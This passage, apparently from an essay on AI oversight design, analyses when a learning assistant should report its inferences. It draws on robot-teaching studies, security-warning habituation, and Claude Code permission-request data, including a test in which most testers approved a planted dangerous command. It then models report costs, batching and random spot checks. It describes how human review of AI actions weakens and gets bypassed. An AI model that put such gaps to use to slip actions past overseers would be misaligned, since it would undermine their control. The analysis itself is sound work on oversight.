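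When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right concept. It learned better under all three questioning schedules. The schedules did not differ significantly from one another, so asking constantly had no clear advantage over asking occasionally.

People disagreed about how pleasant the constant questions were. One found teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or thought they had only a minor role. Two-thirds preferred the schedule in which they invited questions to the other less frequent one. The rest liked not having to make that effort, and some people forgot to invite questions when they had to. Questions that appeared only under certain conditions could seem random. A learner that reports selectively should therefore explain why it is reporting now, for example because the last correction did not match its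 prediction.

The questions didn't save significant time. People overestimated what the silent robot had learned, but they underestimated what the robot that asked questions had learned and kept teaching it after it had finished learning. They couldn't tell from either the questions or the silence when to stop teaching.

People also noticed when a question was pointless. Simon could ask them to change only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes requested an example it could already classify before it could request a more useful one. Most of the questions people declined under the conditional schedule were requests like these. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that such questions may make teachers less willing to answer useful ones.

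The comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone taught the silent robot first, and each schedule used a different concept, and people found some concepts more intuitive than others.

### When people stop reading

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, an effect called *habituation*. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

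*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how this affects behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and rated phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on which permissions these were. At first, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

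The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so even a few a day can cause habituation. A day or more without a warning partly restored their attention. More than a third of the warnings were for risky apps, whereas a good learner's reports are seldom wrong, so attention to the reports may fade faster. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When the message changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

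Claude Code, a coding assistant, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

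Anthropic ran a more revealing controlled test, in which it paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An automated check couldn't replace an overseer who reviews what a system inferred from feedback, because it has no record of what the overseer meant.

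Many users also turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan covers many actions at once and is closer to what the user is trying to achieve, which may make it easier to judge. But users probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds, not because Claude had made a mistake.

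### Confirming without a separate question

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines, have long had to decide how to check what a caller said. With *explicit confirmation*, the system asks, "You want to fly to Boston. Is that right?" With *implicit confirmation*, it includes what it recognized in its next question, such as "What day do you want to fly to Boston?"

Explicit confirmation adds a turn to the conversation even when the system recognized the answer correctly. Implicit confirmation adds only a few words, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If the system mishears "Austin" and names the wrong city while asking for a date, the caller has to object instead of answering, and a system set up to receive a date may misinterpret the objection. The caller may also answer "Tuesday" without noticing the wrong city. Designers often use explicit confirmation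 when the system's confidence is low and implicit confirmation when it is fairly high.

ChatGPT used a kind of implicit confirmation when its travel advice mentioned the user's dislike of cramped seating. A writing assistant could likewise introduce a new draft with "I've kept this short, as in your last edit."

### When does a report pay?

A report is worth showing if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the work and mistakes it causes:

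$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,r$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the inference is wrong, $d$ is the probability that the overseer fixes a wrong inference, and $L$ is the loss avoided by fixing it. On the other side, $c$ is the effort of reading the report, $f$ is the probability that the overseer rejects or changes a correct inference, and $r$ is the resulting loss.

Suppose a writing assistant reports what it learned from each edit. Each report takes the user 4 seconds to read. The user then corrects half of the wrong inferences but mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. A wrong inference adds 60 seconds of editing, and so does mistakenly changing a right one.

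If 10% of the inferences are wrong, an average report saves the user 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3.0 seconds. But it takes 4 seconds to read, and spoiled inferences add 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7 seconds, for a total of 6.7, so the user would be better off without it. If the assistant reports only the most doubtful fifth of its inferences, and 35% of those are wrong, each report saves an average of 10.5 seconds and takes 5.95.

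With these figures, a report is worth making when the chance of an error is above 21%. Habituation raises that threshold. If the user caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of an error would have to be above 63%. Too many unnecessary reports can therefore make the necessary ones worthless.

Implicit confirmation can be worthwhile where a separate report isn't. Suppose it takes 1 second to read, and the user fixes only 30% of wrong inferences but spoils just 1% of right ones because they aren't asked for a verdict. At a 10% error rate, it saves an average of 1.8 seconds and adds 1.54. If the user spoiled as many right inferences as with a separate report, it would add 3.7 seconds and no longer be worthwhile.

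### Choosing what to report, and when

We can use the same figures to compare different schedules over 100 inferences, 10 of them wrong. For batches, we'll assume the assistant lists ten inferences at a time. This cuts reading time to 1 second per inference and halves the share of correct inferences the user mistakenly changes, but the user fixes only 40% of errors because they no longer remember some of the edits clearly.

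| What the assistant reports | Seconds saved | Seconds spent or lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every inference, one at a time | 300 | 670 | −370 |
| Every inference, in batches of ten | 240 | 235 | +5 |
| The most doubtful fifth | 210 | 119 | +91 |
| A random fifth | 60 | 134 | −74 |

Batches roughly break even here, so small changes in the assumptions would determine whether they are worthwhile. They can also reveal a gradual drift too small to mention after any one edit, an advantage the table leaves out. But the assistant may act on a mistake several times before the user sees the list.

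Reporting the doubtful inferences works best, but only if people can correct them. Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that people are least likely to be able to do this when their preferences are weak. If the user fixed fewer than about 28% of the errors among the doubtful inferences, reporting them would add more work than it saved.

A learner can also report when feedback is unexpected. Suppose the kitchen robot is 98% sure its user wants the cup kept low, and the user then picks a high, slow path over a low, fast one, a choice the robot had given a probability of only 13%. The robot may still be fairly confident in its old belief, but this would be a good time to tell the user that the choice was unexpected.

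High stakes can justify a report even when an error is unlikely. If a wrong inference would waste 600 seconds instead of 60, and the other figures stay the same, a report saves time on average once the chance of an error exceeds 2.3%. The designer may need to specify which subjects count as high stakes, because a learner that has misunderstood the user may also misjudge the consequences.

An inference matters more when it lasts than when it affects a single answer. Suppose a wrong entry in an assistant's memory wastes 10 seconds in each of 30 later conversations, or 300 seconds in total. If the assistant quickly relearns correct entries that the user deletes by mistake, so that $r$ stays at 60, a notice is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above about 5%. If deleting a correct entry also wastes 300 seconds, the threshold rises to about 12%. In the study by Dash and colleagues, about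 9% of ChatGPT's memories had weak support or none, which is between the two thresholds. Whether notices are worthwhile could therefore depend on how easy deletions are to undo.

Reporting on request adds almost no work for users until they ask. It suits people who want control, as many of Simon's teachers did, and lets them investigate when something looks wrong. But they have to remember to ask, and some mistakes, like the holiday plan without museums, give them no reason to ask.

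### Random spot checks

Selective reporting depends on the learner's own estimate of $p$, so it misses confident mistakes, as the kitchen robot's questions did. Having the learner report surprises may not help either, because as long as every path the user approves is both low and slow, each one seems to confirm the robot's belief that the cup should stay low.

Designers can reduce this problem by estimating $p$ from how often similar inferences have been wrong, rather than from the learner's confidence. They could give habits inferred from a single request a higher error rate than facts the user stated. This wouldn't catch a confident mistake of a kind that has rarely occurred before.

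Random spot checks can reveal errors that selective reports never cover, because the learner's confidence doesn't affect which inferences are checked. In the writing example, the assistant could report the most doubtful fifth and a random 5% of the rest. Only three of the 80 inferences it is more confident about are wrong, so four spot checks would save about 5 seconds on average and take about 28. The net benefit of reporting would fall from 91 seconds to 68 per 100 inferences, but the designer would learn something about the errors the assistant makes when it is more confident.

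Spot checks work best against mistakes that recur. If the learner reports a mistaken belief 5% of the times it uses it, and the overseer fixes half of the errors they see, the chance of a correction is 2.5% per use, so a mistake that matters only once will usually go uncorrected. After 50 uses, there is a 72% chance that the overseer has corrected it, and after 100, a 92% chance. These figures assume that an overseer who misses the error once is no more likely to miss it again, which is probably optimistic.

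Spot checks also work only if overseers read the reports carefully. Designers could measure this with a version of Anthropic's test, by occasionally showing a deliberately wrong report and counting how often overseers object. The learner would have to ignore the answers to these reports, and the system should tell overseers afterwards which reports were planted. If overseers rarely object, showing them more reports is unlikely to help, and comparing hidden predictions with their choices would be a better check.
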